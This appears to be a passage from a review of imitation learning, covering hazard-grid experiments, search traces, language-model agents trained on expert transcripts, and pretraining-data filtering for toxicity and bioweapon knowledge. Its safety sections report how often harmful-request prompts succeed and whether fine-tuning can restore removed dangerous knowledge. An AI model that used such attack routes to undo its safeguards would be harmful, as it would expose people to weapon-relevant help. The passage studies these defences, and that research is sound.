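The experiment uses ten grids of 20 by 20 squares, each with one to four rectangular hazard zones. An agent loses 1 point for entering an ordinary square, loses 20 for entering a hazard square, and gains 100 for reaching the goal. The expert takes the best path around the hazards. The novice knows where the goal is but not where the hazards are, so it walks through any in its way. After the novice makes two consecutive moves in a hazard zone, the expert takes over and finishes the route. If the novice misses the hazards, the expert never steps in.

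For each grid, the researchers trained one small transformer on 100,000 expert routes and another on 100,000 novice routes with corrections. Each route listed the start, the goal, and then every square and move in order. No route started or ended in a hazard zone. The tests used new pairs of start and goal squares, 320 of each kind:

| Test | Expert-only model | Model trained on corrected novices |
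|---|---|---|
| Safe: the novice's route misses the hazards | Generally does well | Generally does well |
| Hazardous: the novice's route crosses them | Generally avoids the hazards | Reaches the goal but doesn't learn to avoid the hazards |
| Recovery: the route starts inside a hazard zone | Fails to produce valid routes | Often produces a valid route, and sometimes the best one |

The expert-only model's failure in the recovery test is another example of the fork problem. Yu and colleagues suggest that expert data doesn't constrain a model enough for it to infer that it should leave a hazard zone. A simpler reason may be that the model hasn't learned where the hazard squares are, since each square has its own token and expert routes would rarely if ever include those squares. A model that received coordinates might have generalised from neighbouring squares to find the way.

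The other model fails in the hazardous test, as we would expect from cloning. Most routes in its data begin with a novice's choices, so it starts as a novice would.

### Labelling who acted

Yu and colleagues then marked who was acting by placing a "novice" token before the novice's moves and an "expert" token before the expert's, including at the point where the expert took over. The model learned what the tokens meant only from the data. They also varied the share of complete expert routes and tested the models on hazardous trials.

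When only 500 of the 100,000 routes (0.5%) were complete expert routes, models trained with labels and prompted with the expert token produced the optimal path about 30% of the time. Models trained without labels almost never did. Their success rose only in proportion to the share of expert routes, as it would if they were imitating an actor picked at random from the data.

The figure of 0.5% understates how much expert behaviour the labelled models were trained on, since every correction also ended with expert moves. To measure the value of these moves, the researchers replaced the corrected routes with routes that the novice completed alone, but kept the labels. The corrected routes gave better results when complete expert routes made up 5% of the data or less, and about the same results above that. The corrected routes were about 6% longer on average, but they kept a substantial advantage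 when the researchers equalised the number of tokens.

Models trained with labels failed entirely when the prompt left out the expert token. Hiding some of the labels during training fixed this. The models then performed about as well without the token as models trained without labels, and still did better with it.

### Searches with the dead ends left in

Written solutions to problems have a similar gap, because authors usually remove their false starts. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested whether leaving them in helps. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target.

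*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example in which the numbers 2, 3 and 5 must all be used to make 10. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, but using the remaining 3 gives 13 or 7. It goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1. Finally it tries 2 + 3 = 5, and then 5 + 5 = 10. A solution-only record would contain just the last two sums, while a record of the full search also includes the failed steps and their results.

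Gandhi and colleagues trained one 250-million-parameter model on 500,000 searches by simple programs, and another on the optimal solutions to the same problems. Both received the same number of training updates. Only 57% of the searches succeeded, but the model trained on them solved 51.27% of problems with new combinations of numbers, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on solutions. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the search model also solved about 36% of a sample of training problems that the programs had failed to solve.

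That comparison gave the search model more computation, since it could try many combinations within one long answer while the solution-only model wrote a single short one. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this by letting the solution-only model make many separate attempts and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With equal computation, the solution-only model did better on Countdown, and the search model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles.

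On Countdown, the search model had learned the program's inefficiencies along with its ability to backtrack. It made similar mistakes to the program and didn't improve with size. When the researchers shortened the searches by leaving out one intermediate step, it did about as well as the solution-only model. After reinforcement learning, the original search model solved nearly 70% of problems, well above the program's 57%. The same training made the solution-only model much better on its first attempt, but its attempts became so alike that further ones added little.

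Qin and colleagues link the advantage on Sudoku to the game's deeper search. Their method assumes that someone can check every attempt, which is easy in both games but not in many real tasks.

Including false starts in the training data matters more when nobody could know the right step in advance. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, built a maze-like task that shows the model only the exits from its current position, so a reasonable choice can lead to a dead end several moves later. Training on failed branches, each labelled with the point to return to, raised the share of mazes solved by 72.7 percentage points over training on correct paths alone. Part of that gap comes from the design, because the task often requires going back and the correct paths contain no examples of it. The gains were smaller on four-by-four Sudoku (17 to 18 points) and on a block-stacking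 puzzle (13 points).

### What random play can't reach

If mistakes are useful, the easiest way to get them is from a program that acts at random. Random data can teach basic rules. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), a model trained on arithmetic searches made errors in calculation and in tracking which numbers were left. The researchers added an earlier stage of training on random searches, in which every calculation was valid but the search didn't have to reach the target. However, when progress takes skill, random play stays near the start of the task, as with the door that opens only after ten correct moves.

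*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) studies learned simulators for 26 Atari games. Random players never reach the later stages of games such as *Hero* and *Frostbite*, so a simulator trained on their play would have no examples of those stages. Kim argues that training on expert play alone is no better, because the simulator typically collapses when a player strays slightly from the expert's path.

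Kim therefore collected 100,000 steps per game from a skilled program that sometimes acted at random. At step $i$, the chance of a random action was

$$p_i=1-\frac{\log_{10}(1+i)}{5}.$$

The chance of a random action starts at 100% and falls to 40% after 1,000 steps, 20% after 10,000 and 6% after 50,000. Only about 9% of all actions are random, so most of the data come from fairly skilled play, which can reach the later stages and still includes occasional mistakes there.

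New policies trained entirely inside the simulators reached a median score of 0.77 in the real games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the skilled program scores 1. This shows that mixed data can produce useful simulators. But Kim didn't train any on purely random or purely expert data, so the experiment doesn't show how much mixing helped. The argument for mixing is based on which parts of the games each kind of player can reach.

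### Choosing what to add

For a robot that repeats a known task, the most useful data to add shows situations close to the expert's path, with a consistent response to each. Where small random pushes are safe, they produce this data with little effort. If the learner keeps making a mistake that random pushes wouldn't produce, the expert needs to correct it in the states where it happens.

To learn to predict consequences, a model needs examples of different actions in the same situation, together with their results. Noisy demonstrations can help with this too, but only if the log includes both the action the expert intended and the one carried out. An engineer couldn't learn the effects of random changes to the chemical reactor's controls, for example, if the log left those changes out. A policy should train on the intended action and a simulator on the executed one. Small amounts of noise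 won't show what happens when a robot drops a cup, so a simulator also needs examples of deliberate failures, such as counterfactual replays. Language-model agents can gather similar evidence through early experience, in which they try alternatives to the expert's actions and learn from the results.

Random play is a good way to teach a model a map or a set of rules when every part of the environment is easy to reach or when recordings can start anywhere, as the Manhattan walks did. Otherwise a skilled player has to reach the difficult places first and then try unusual actions there.

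False starts are worth including in written solutions when the task involves hidden information or a deep search, but long records of a poor search method can teach the model that method. When a dataset mixes skilled and unskilled actors, it should label who did what, at least some of the time, so that a user can ask the model to act like the expert.

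## Language-model agents trained on expert transcripts

A language-model agent reads a web page, a file or a program's output, writes a command, reads the result, and then writes the next command. Developers often train an agent by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model on transcripts of a person or a stronger model doing similar tasks.

### What successful transcripts leave out

Fine-tuning on a transcript is behaviour cloning. The state is the whole conversation so far, and the action is the agent's next reply, including its written reasoning. Developers commonly mask the environment's messages in the training loss, so the model receives them as input but isn't trained to predict them. The transcript may contain plenty of information about how a computer responds to commands, but cloning the replies doesn't directly teach the model that information.

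The transcript also contains responses only to the expert's commands. If an expert books a flight without a mistake, the record doesn't include the error message for an invalid date, the dead end after a wrong click, or the page for a fare the expert rejected. Developers then narrow the data further by discarding failures. *MLExpert* (2026), which trains agents to do machine-learning engineering, runs the submitted solutions and keeps only transcripts whose solutions meet a quality threshold. Those transcripts retain feedback and revisions, so the data include some mistakes that the agent later fixed.

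### Trying the actions the expert rejected

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, fill part of this gap without rewards or further help from an expert. For each state in the expert transcripts, they:

1. collect several alternatives to the expert's action, usually by asking the model they are training;
2. carry out each alternative in the environment;
3. record the state that follows.

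In the flight example, the data would now include the error message for the invalid date. Zhang and colleagues use these records in two ways.

The first, implicit world modelling, trains the model to predict the text of the next state $s'$ from a state $s$ and an alternative action $a'$, with the loss $-\log p_\theta(s'\mid s,a')$. The training data for this stage also include the expert's actions and their results. After one pass through these examples, the same model trains on the expert's actions in the usual way. The total number of training updates is the same as for imitation alone.

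The second is self-reflection. The model receives the expert's action, the alternatives and the result of each, and writes an explanation $c$ of why the expert's action $a$ is preferable. For example, if the expert has a $20 budget and chooses a $15 blue shirt over a $30 red one, the explanation is that the red shirt is too expensive. The model then learns to produce the explanation and the expert's action from the state $s$ alone, with the loss $-\log p_\theta(c,a\mid s)$. The training data also includes ordinary expert examples.

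The researchers tested three models, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, in eight environments. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's success rates, except for SearchQA, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Environment | Task | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text simulation | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
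| ScienceWorld | Experiments in a simulated laboratory | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | Itineraries for several days | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 | Multi-step use of software functions | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench | Customer service for a shop | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | Questions that need several searches | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | Finding and buying a product | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
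| WebArena-Lite | Tasks on realistic websites | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods outperformed imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. On WebShop, they did better with an eighth of the expert transcripts than imitation did with all of them.

Two comparisons suggest that the gains come at least partly from the results of the alternative actions, not just from extra text or extra actions. When the model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or outcomes, its success rate on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Another version used direct preference optimization on the same alternatives, learning only that the expert's action was better. Its training was unstable, and its best score before it collapsed was 53.1%, lower than either early-experience method.

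### Unfamiliar tasks and later reinforcement learning

The gains from world modelling were sometimes larger on tasks unlike those in training. On ALFWorld's out-of-distribution tasks, the success rate of the 8-billion-parameter imitator fell from 80.5% to 63.3%, while that of the version with world modelling fell only from 85.9% to 78.1%. But for the smallest model, the advantage of world modelling shrank from 5.5 points to 3.1. Improvements on unfamiliar BFCLv3 tasks ranged from 0.7 to 8.5 points.

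The BFCLv3 results also show a limit of the method. The expert transcripts came only from tasks in which the agent had every function it needed. On tasks where a necessary function was missing at first, the original 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 8.0% of the time. Imitation cut this to 1.3%, world modelling to 4.0% and self-reflection to zero. These differences amount to a handful of tasks, and the other two models didn't follow the same pattern. But the alternative actions all start from states the expert reached, so the agent never trains on a state where a needed function is missing.

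Zhang and colleagues then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version of the model. The table gives success rates before and after this training, again for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Starting point | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0 → 83.6 | 0.0 → 0.8 |
| Imitation | 80.5 → 93.8 | 47.3 → 80.5 |
| World modelling | 85.9 → 97.7 | 58.6 → 91.4 |
| Self-reflection | 85.2 → 98.5 | 58.2 → 89.8 |

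Reinforcement learning gives every version experience of its own mistakes, but the early-experience versions stayed ahead. The original model learned almost nothing on WebShop, probably because it never succeeded there at the start and so had almost no rewarded attempts to learn from. All the runs had the same number of steps, so longer training might still have let the imitator catch up.

Returning to a recorded state to try another action is easy in a simulated shop, but on a real website, testing the "Buy Now" button costs money.

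### Measuring drift over a transcript

In early experience training, the agent takes only one step away from the expert's path. But an agent that makes a mistake early in a long coding task may need to recover dozens of turns later, when the transcript it is reading contains its own earlier commands and reasoning.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far such transcripts drift from an expert's. They chose ten software bugs and collected 50 attempts from each model. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two students had already trained on its transcripts. A separate network converted the conversation up to each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers. For each turn, the researchers compared the averages $m$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the student's and the expert's lists, using the Fréchet distance:

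$$d^2=\lVert m_S-m_E\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right).$$

The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. The distance between samples of the expert's attempts stayed very low throughout.

This is evidence of covariate shift in language-model agents, but the measure is crude. Each estimate used only ten conversations to describe a spread in 4,096 dimensions. The measure also counts differences in writing style, and because each turn's text includes all the turns before it, an early difference remains in every later measurement. The distance shows that the student's conversations become unlike the expert's, but not how much of the difference affects the task.

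### Handing control to the expert midway

Lauffer and colleagues' remedy adapts DAgger, which asks an expert what to do in the states a learner reaches. In their version, the expert also finishes the task:

1. The student starts fixing a bug.
2. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the expert takes over.
3. Software rewrites the conversation in the expert's usual format. The expert doesn't know that another model wrote the earlier turns.
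4. The expert continues until it submits a fix or runs out of time.
5. The researchers keep the transcript if the fix passes all the automatic tests, and train the student only on the expert's turns.

In one transcript, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it. Letting the expert finish makes it possible to judge the corrections by the final result, which DAgger's single recommended actions wouldn't allow. But the method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because the states after the handover come from the expert's behaviour rather than the student's.

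The table shows how many problems a 32-billion-parameter student model solved after further training, out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software issues.

| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert transcripts | 36.0% |
| 961 handover and 961 expert transcripts | 39.0% |
| 961 handover and 2,000 expert transcripts | 40.0% |
| Handover training that includes the student's turns | 31.8% |
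| Handover training without the filter for repetition | 36.4% |

Replacing about a third of the expert transcripts with handovers, while keeping the total nearly the same, led the model to solve 20 more problems. A 7-billion-parameter student model also gained more from handovers than from ordinary expert transcripts.

The gains depended on what the researchers left out of training. Copying the student's turns as well as the expert's removed almost all the benefit for the larger model, but made no difference for the smaller one. The filter discarded transcripts in which an agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. Successful attempts were not always worth copying. Some of the discarded ones had passed every test, because an agent can waste many turns and still fix an easy bug, and training the larger student only on its own successful attempts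 severely reduced its performance.

Students trained on later handovers solved slightly more of the problems (31.0% for handovers at turns 0–6, 32.4% for turns 7–15 and 32.6% for turns 16–30), but differences this small could be due to chance.

### Simulators trained on one agent's behaviour

A language model can also learn to simulate the environment. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict an environment's next message from the conversation and the agent's latest action. Most of their data came from tens of thousands of attempts by GPT-4o in each environment, including failures. A 7-billion-parameter simulator's predictions exactly matched the next message in 99.9% of cases in ALFWorld and 98.6% in ScienceWorld, but only 79.1% in WebShop, where search results vary.

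To test longer sequences, the researchers let an agent complete a task inside the simulator and then replayed its actions in the real environment. They calculated

$$\text{consistency ratio}=\frac{\text{success rate of replayed actions}}{\text{agent's usual success rate in the real environment}}.$$

The average over seven agents was 0.96 in ALFWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. The figure for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent, was only 0.16 in WebShop. Li and colleagues attribute such results to weaker agents taking actions unlike those in the training data. New room types and layouts in ALFWorld caused much less trouble, and the replayed success rates stayed close to the real ones.

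They then tested behavioural coverage directly in ScienceWorld. They trained one simulator on 4,000 attempts by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 attempts from each of four agents, including GPT-4o. The table shows success rates for agents whose behaviour was in neither dataset. "Simulated" is the success rate according to the simulator, and "replayed" is the rate when the same actions were run in the real environment.

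| Agent | Real | GPT-4o data: simulated | GPT-4o data: replayed | Mixed data: simulated | Mixed data: replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 5.6% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 36.8% | 32.3% | 39.0% | 51.3% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.4% | 28.7% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 36.9% | 51.8% | 56.9% | 45.6% |
| Average | 37.2% | 25.9% | 33.3% | 43.5% | 33.7% |

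GPT-4o-mini's consistency ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 with the mixed data, which Li and colleagues present as evidence that transcripts from a single expert are not enough. But its real success rate is so low that a difference of about four percentage points accounts for this large rise. GPT-4.1's ratio didn't change, Gemini's fell from 0.92 to 0.82, and the average replayed success rate barely moved.

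The simulator trained only on GPT-4o data underestimated the four agents' real success rates by 11 points on average, while the mixed-data simulator overestimated them by 6, declaring more successes than the replays confirmed. Mixing data from skilled agents therefore made the estimates more accurate overall, but the improvement was modest and uneven. The study doesn't show what adding deliberately poor behaviour would have done.

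### When random actions make worse training data

In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested random moves as training data in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them.

Their usual method starts with the model's own attempts. At each turn the model describes the board, predicts the next board and chooses its moves. Software replaces the descriptions and predictions with the true boards, and the model trains on the corrected transcript before reinforcement learning begins. For the comparison, the researchers replaced the model's moves with random ones and its reasoning with a fixed sentence, "I will push the box to the target."

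The table shows results after reinforcement learning for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Preparation | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| Own attempts, one pass | 29.2% | 52.7% |
| Own attempts, five passes | 59.8% | 69.5% |
| Random moves, one pass | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Random moves, five passes | 20.2% | 50.0% |

Preparing the model with random moves gave worse results than no preparation. However, the training loss covered the moves and the fixed sentence given as the reason for each one, as well as the predicted boards, so the model learned to act randomly and repeat that sentence. The random data may have taught it something useful about Sokoban while damaging its policy. Each figure also comes from a single run.

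The ALFWorld experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. At each state on an expert's path, they randomly chose eight alternatives from the list of permitted actions. The model first learned only to predict the results of these actions, then trained on the expert's actions. Its performance improved. Random actions can therefore help a model learn how an environment responds, even when they are bad examples of what to do.

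### How laboratories train agents now

Most of these experiments used small models and compared imitation alone with imitation plus one other ingredient, whereas current agents go through several kinds of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a common order in which imitation establishes the form of the answers and reinforcement learning then improves the model's judgment. Some labs repeat the cycle. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was trained on a small set of curated examples, then with reinforcement learning, then with supervised learning on its own best outputs, and then with more reinforcement learning.

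Reinforcement learning can supply a large amount of non-expert experience. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection gave its Beam model a short supervised stage to teach it formats and tool-call syntax, then generated more than 100 million attempts at nearly one million tasks in four weeks. The tasks included software engineering, web search and office work. Reflection removed tasks on which the model nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded, so the attempts at a typical task included both successes and failures. Beam therefore encountered many of the errors and dead ends that expert transcripts leave out.

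An agent that practises on its own attempts may still not explore widely. In Chen and colleagues' Sokoban experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 16.3% to 25.6%, but its rate of succeeding at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. The model became more reliable on some puzzles but lost the variety that let it solve others. In ALFWorld and WebShop, both rates rose.

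Imitation also plays a larger part in some recipes than in Beam's. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of models that learn from agent transcripts well before reinforcement learning starts. The largest model then trains by reinforcement learning in five areas, followed by a final supervised round on demonstrations. That round took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 for reinforcement learning. None of the five areas is specifically software engineering, and the project used its public coding tasks to generate more transcripts for the supervised round. Much of this model's training in coding is therefore still imitation.

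For some sources, the project keeps failed tool calls in the transcripts if the environment returned an error, the agent didn't simply repeat the call, there were no more than three errors in a row, and the last turn with a tool call succeeded. The model can learn from these examples how to recover from an error, but the rule excludes attempts that never recovered.

Another part of the same pipeline prevents mistakes. A solver model completed 54.1% of about 169,000 tasks by itself. An advisor with access to hidden information then helped it retry the failed tasks, which raised the total to 73.0%. When the advisor objects to a planned step, the solver writes a new one, and the transcript contains only the replacement. The extra successes cover harder tasks, but their transcripts don't show what the rejected steps would have done.

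Other supervised stages fall between copying an expert and learning from experience. When a laboratory trains a model on its own best outputs, as with DeepSeek-R1, the data cover situations the model itself reaches, but the failures have been filtered out. Reflection combined specialised versions of Beam through on-policy distillation, in which a student acts and stronger models supply the targets for its choices. As in DAgger, the student learns by imitation in states it reached itself.

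Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent only on the words it produces, so an agent may see millions of error messages without ever being trained directly to predict one. Alibaba's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) adds this objective. In one experiment, a model learned through reinforcement learning to predict how terminals, websites and other environments would respond to an action. Without further training, it then improved on all seven agent benchmarks tested, including from 33.3% to 39.6% on terminal tasks and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

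In one task, the agent had to configure a mail server that was rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before this training, it predicted that changing the routing settings would be enough, and it ran out of time. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the routing, so it added the address to the list of valid recipients. Across a set of terminal tasks, the accuracy of its explicit predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. The comparison doesn't include a model given the same amount of other reinforcement learning, so part of the improvement on the benchmarks may come from extra training in general.

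## Language models trained on selected human writing

Language models first train on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. This text mixes expert and non-expert writing. On a car forum, for example, one person might recommend the wrong fuse, another explain what it would do to the wiring, and a third report that this happened. A model trained on this thread learns from a bad action and its consequences, which recordings of a skilled mechanic might never include. The results for taxi routes and board games therefore don't carry over directly to pretraining on unselected text.

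Developers then narrow the data by filtering out some text before pretraining and, after pretraining, fine-tuning the model on answers chosen as good examples. Filtering mainly affects which subjects and kinds of behaviour the model is trained on, while fine-tuning mainly affects how it responds.

### Leaving toxic text in

Developers often remove toxic text from training data so that a model won't imitate it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving some in makes the model's toxicity easier to control later.

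They began with a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, so the directions representing the patterns had to overlap. With $v_i$ as the direction for pattern $i$, scaled to length 1, they measured its overlap as

$$E_i=\max_{j\ne i}|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

A value of 1 means that the direction is the same as another one or exactly opposite to it, so editing either pattern also changes the other. Patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more than others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples.

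They then trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abusive content. The share of 4chan text ranged from zero to 25%. Linear probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the 25% model than in the clean one, and probes were especially accurate on more of the model's components.

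To reduce toxicity, the researchers shifted the activations of 30 components along the probes' directions as the model wrote. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model, which gave the best results. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model predicts ordinary text worse.

| Steering | Toxicity: clean | Toxicity: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
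| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text much better. On a second set of prompts the advantage was smaller, at 20.1 compared with 24.8 for weak steering.

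The toxic text helped less with ordinary fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, toxicity was 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the 10% model. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the scores were 38.9 and 27.5. Strong steering also left the 10% model somewhat more resistant to prompts designed to produce harmful answers (38.5% succeeded, compared with 46%), but with 200 prompts this difference could be due to chance.

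The models with 4chan text also trained on more text overall, because the 4chan text was added to a fixed amount of clean text. The extra text might explain part of the small gain in probe accuracy, though probably not the large drop in toxicity under steering. The result resembles that of the shortest-path taxi model, in which position was easier to read with a probe than to edit.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

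O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training text to keep models from learning biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. Such filtering matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since further training can quickly undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

The researchers' filter flags documents that contain at least two terms from a keyword list, then uses a small classifier to select which of them to remove. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

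The filtered models scored at about chance when they judged each possible answer separately on questions about the removed subjects. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had failed with less than a tenth of that training.

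However, the filtered models could still understand text about the facts they lacked, and they did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, made it harder for them to use such passages.

### Filtering for good conduct

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Pretraining* that removing all the harmful text from a model's pretraining data made the model worse at handling harmful requests. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of these pages. They then gave all the models the same kind of instruction and safety tuning, and afterwards fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after all this training.

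| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Harmless text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

A language model produced the rewritten text by adding context to pages with scores from 1 to 3. For example, it turned a page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The refusals were based on the most harmful pages, and the moral education consisted of articles explaining why such requests are wrong.

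Training only on harmless text raised the success rate by five points. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of exposure to unsafe patterns, but the selection also reduced the variety of subjects in the data. The later improvements are larger but don't show that harmful text itself is useful, since refusals and moral lessons directly demonstrate the desired behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also adds synthetic documents to the pretraining mix and reports better behavior with little effect on general ability.

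Maini and colleagues also tried leaving harmful text in the data and marking it with a warning tag, like the labels that separated novices from experts in the grid experiment. When the model wrote, their software avoided continuations likely to lead to the tag. Together with the other additions, this cut the success rate to about 8%. When they introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.

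### Whether the two goals conflict

The studies filtered different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether filtering makes a model safer. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. A technical fact may appear in only a few documents, so removing them removes the fact, whereas a model can pick up rudeness from almost any text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested variants of one of Maini and colleagues' filtered models, which were not consistently harder to corrupt through fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

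This proposal fits the results from simpler environments. A language model might infer rudeness from polite text, much as a chess model can tell from good moves that a terrible queen move is legal. But it would have no way to infer a laboratory procedure that its training text left out, just as a model that learns from a walker's route can't learn about a pit on a path the walker never took. The proposal remains a hypothesis, since the studies used different models, subjects and tests.

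A developer may want a model that lacks dangerous knowledge but still recognises a dangerous request, and these goals could conflict. The conflict matters especially if the model can search the web, because it could then find and use the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their models to follow instructions, so their experiments don't show whether ignorance of a subject makes a model worse at declining requests about it.

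### Copying a writer who knows more

Fine-tuning can cause a different problem, even if every example is true. Suppose people who live near various bakeries answer questions about closing times. They know the answers, so they write "It closes at five" or "It closes at six" without hedging. A model learning to imitate them doesn't know when a particular bakery closes. If $x$ is the question, $h$ is what the writer knows and $a$ is the answer, the best prediction of the writer's answer is

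$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,h).$$

Suppose the model gives five o'clock a probability of 50%, six o'clock 30% and seven o'clock 20%. It will then give each answer with that frequency, always in an unhedged sentence such as "It closes at five." If these probabilities are accurate, its answer will be right only $0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=38\%$ of the time, but a reader will see only one confident sentence that doesn't show the model's uncertainty.

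Leo Gao argued in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, that a model trained to imitate people who rarely need to ask questions will ask just as rarely, however little it knows. Developers could give the model everything those people knew, but if they forget something, the model will guess without any sign that it is guessing.

The mismatch can also involve skill. In one of Gao's examples, a model will use a calculator too seldom if it is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it copies, and too often if it is better. A model that has more knowledge than its demonstrators will gather information it doesn't need. Gao expected reinforcement learning to reduce such errors, because overconfidence and excessive caution both lose reward, but warned that a badly chosen reward can cause other problems.

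### Treating a guess as evidence

A clone's guess can also mislead its later predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one, so in recordings of this expert, every opened box contains the prize.

Now a model that hasn't been told where the prize is imitates the expert. It has to choose a box at random, and its chance of finding the prize is one half. But if it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it will predict a prize with certainty. With $\theta$ as the prize's location and $a$ as the chosen box, the mistake is to use the first of these probabilities instead of the second:

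$$P(\theta=a\mid a)=1,\qquad P(\theta=a\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=P(\theta=a)=\tfrac12.$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that something other than knowledge of the prize determined the choice. Likewise, when a clone of the walker turns right, its turn provides no evidence of a pit on the left.

In the bakery example, a model that guessed "It closes at five" might then advise a customer not to come at half past five. That advice would be justified if a local had said when the bakery closes. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem disappears when the model can observe everything relevant that the expert knew, and that it shrinks when the observations are rich enough to reveal the missing information. Their argument describes an ideal predictor, so experiments are needed to measure how much the problem matters in trained language models.

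### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Before fine-tuning PaLM 2, a Google language model, they asked it each question many times and classified a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

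The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did almost no harm if the researchers stopped training when results on a separate set of questions were best. Longer training did much more damage. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% when they stopped early and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. Its accuracy on questions that the original model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

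Training on only the most familiar facts wasn't the best choice either. The resulting model scored 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for one trained on facts the original model sometimes got right. Most of the difference came from test questions that the original model had also answered unreliably, so the training examples were too narrow in difficulty.

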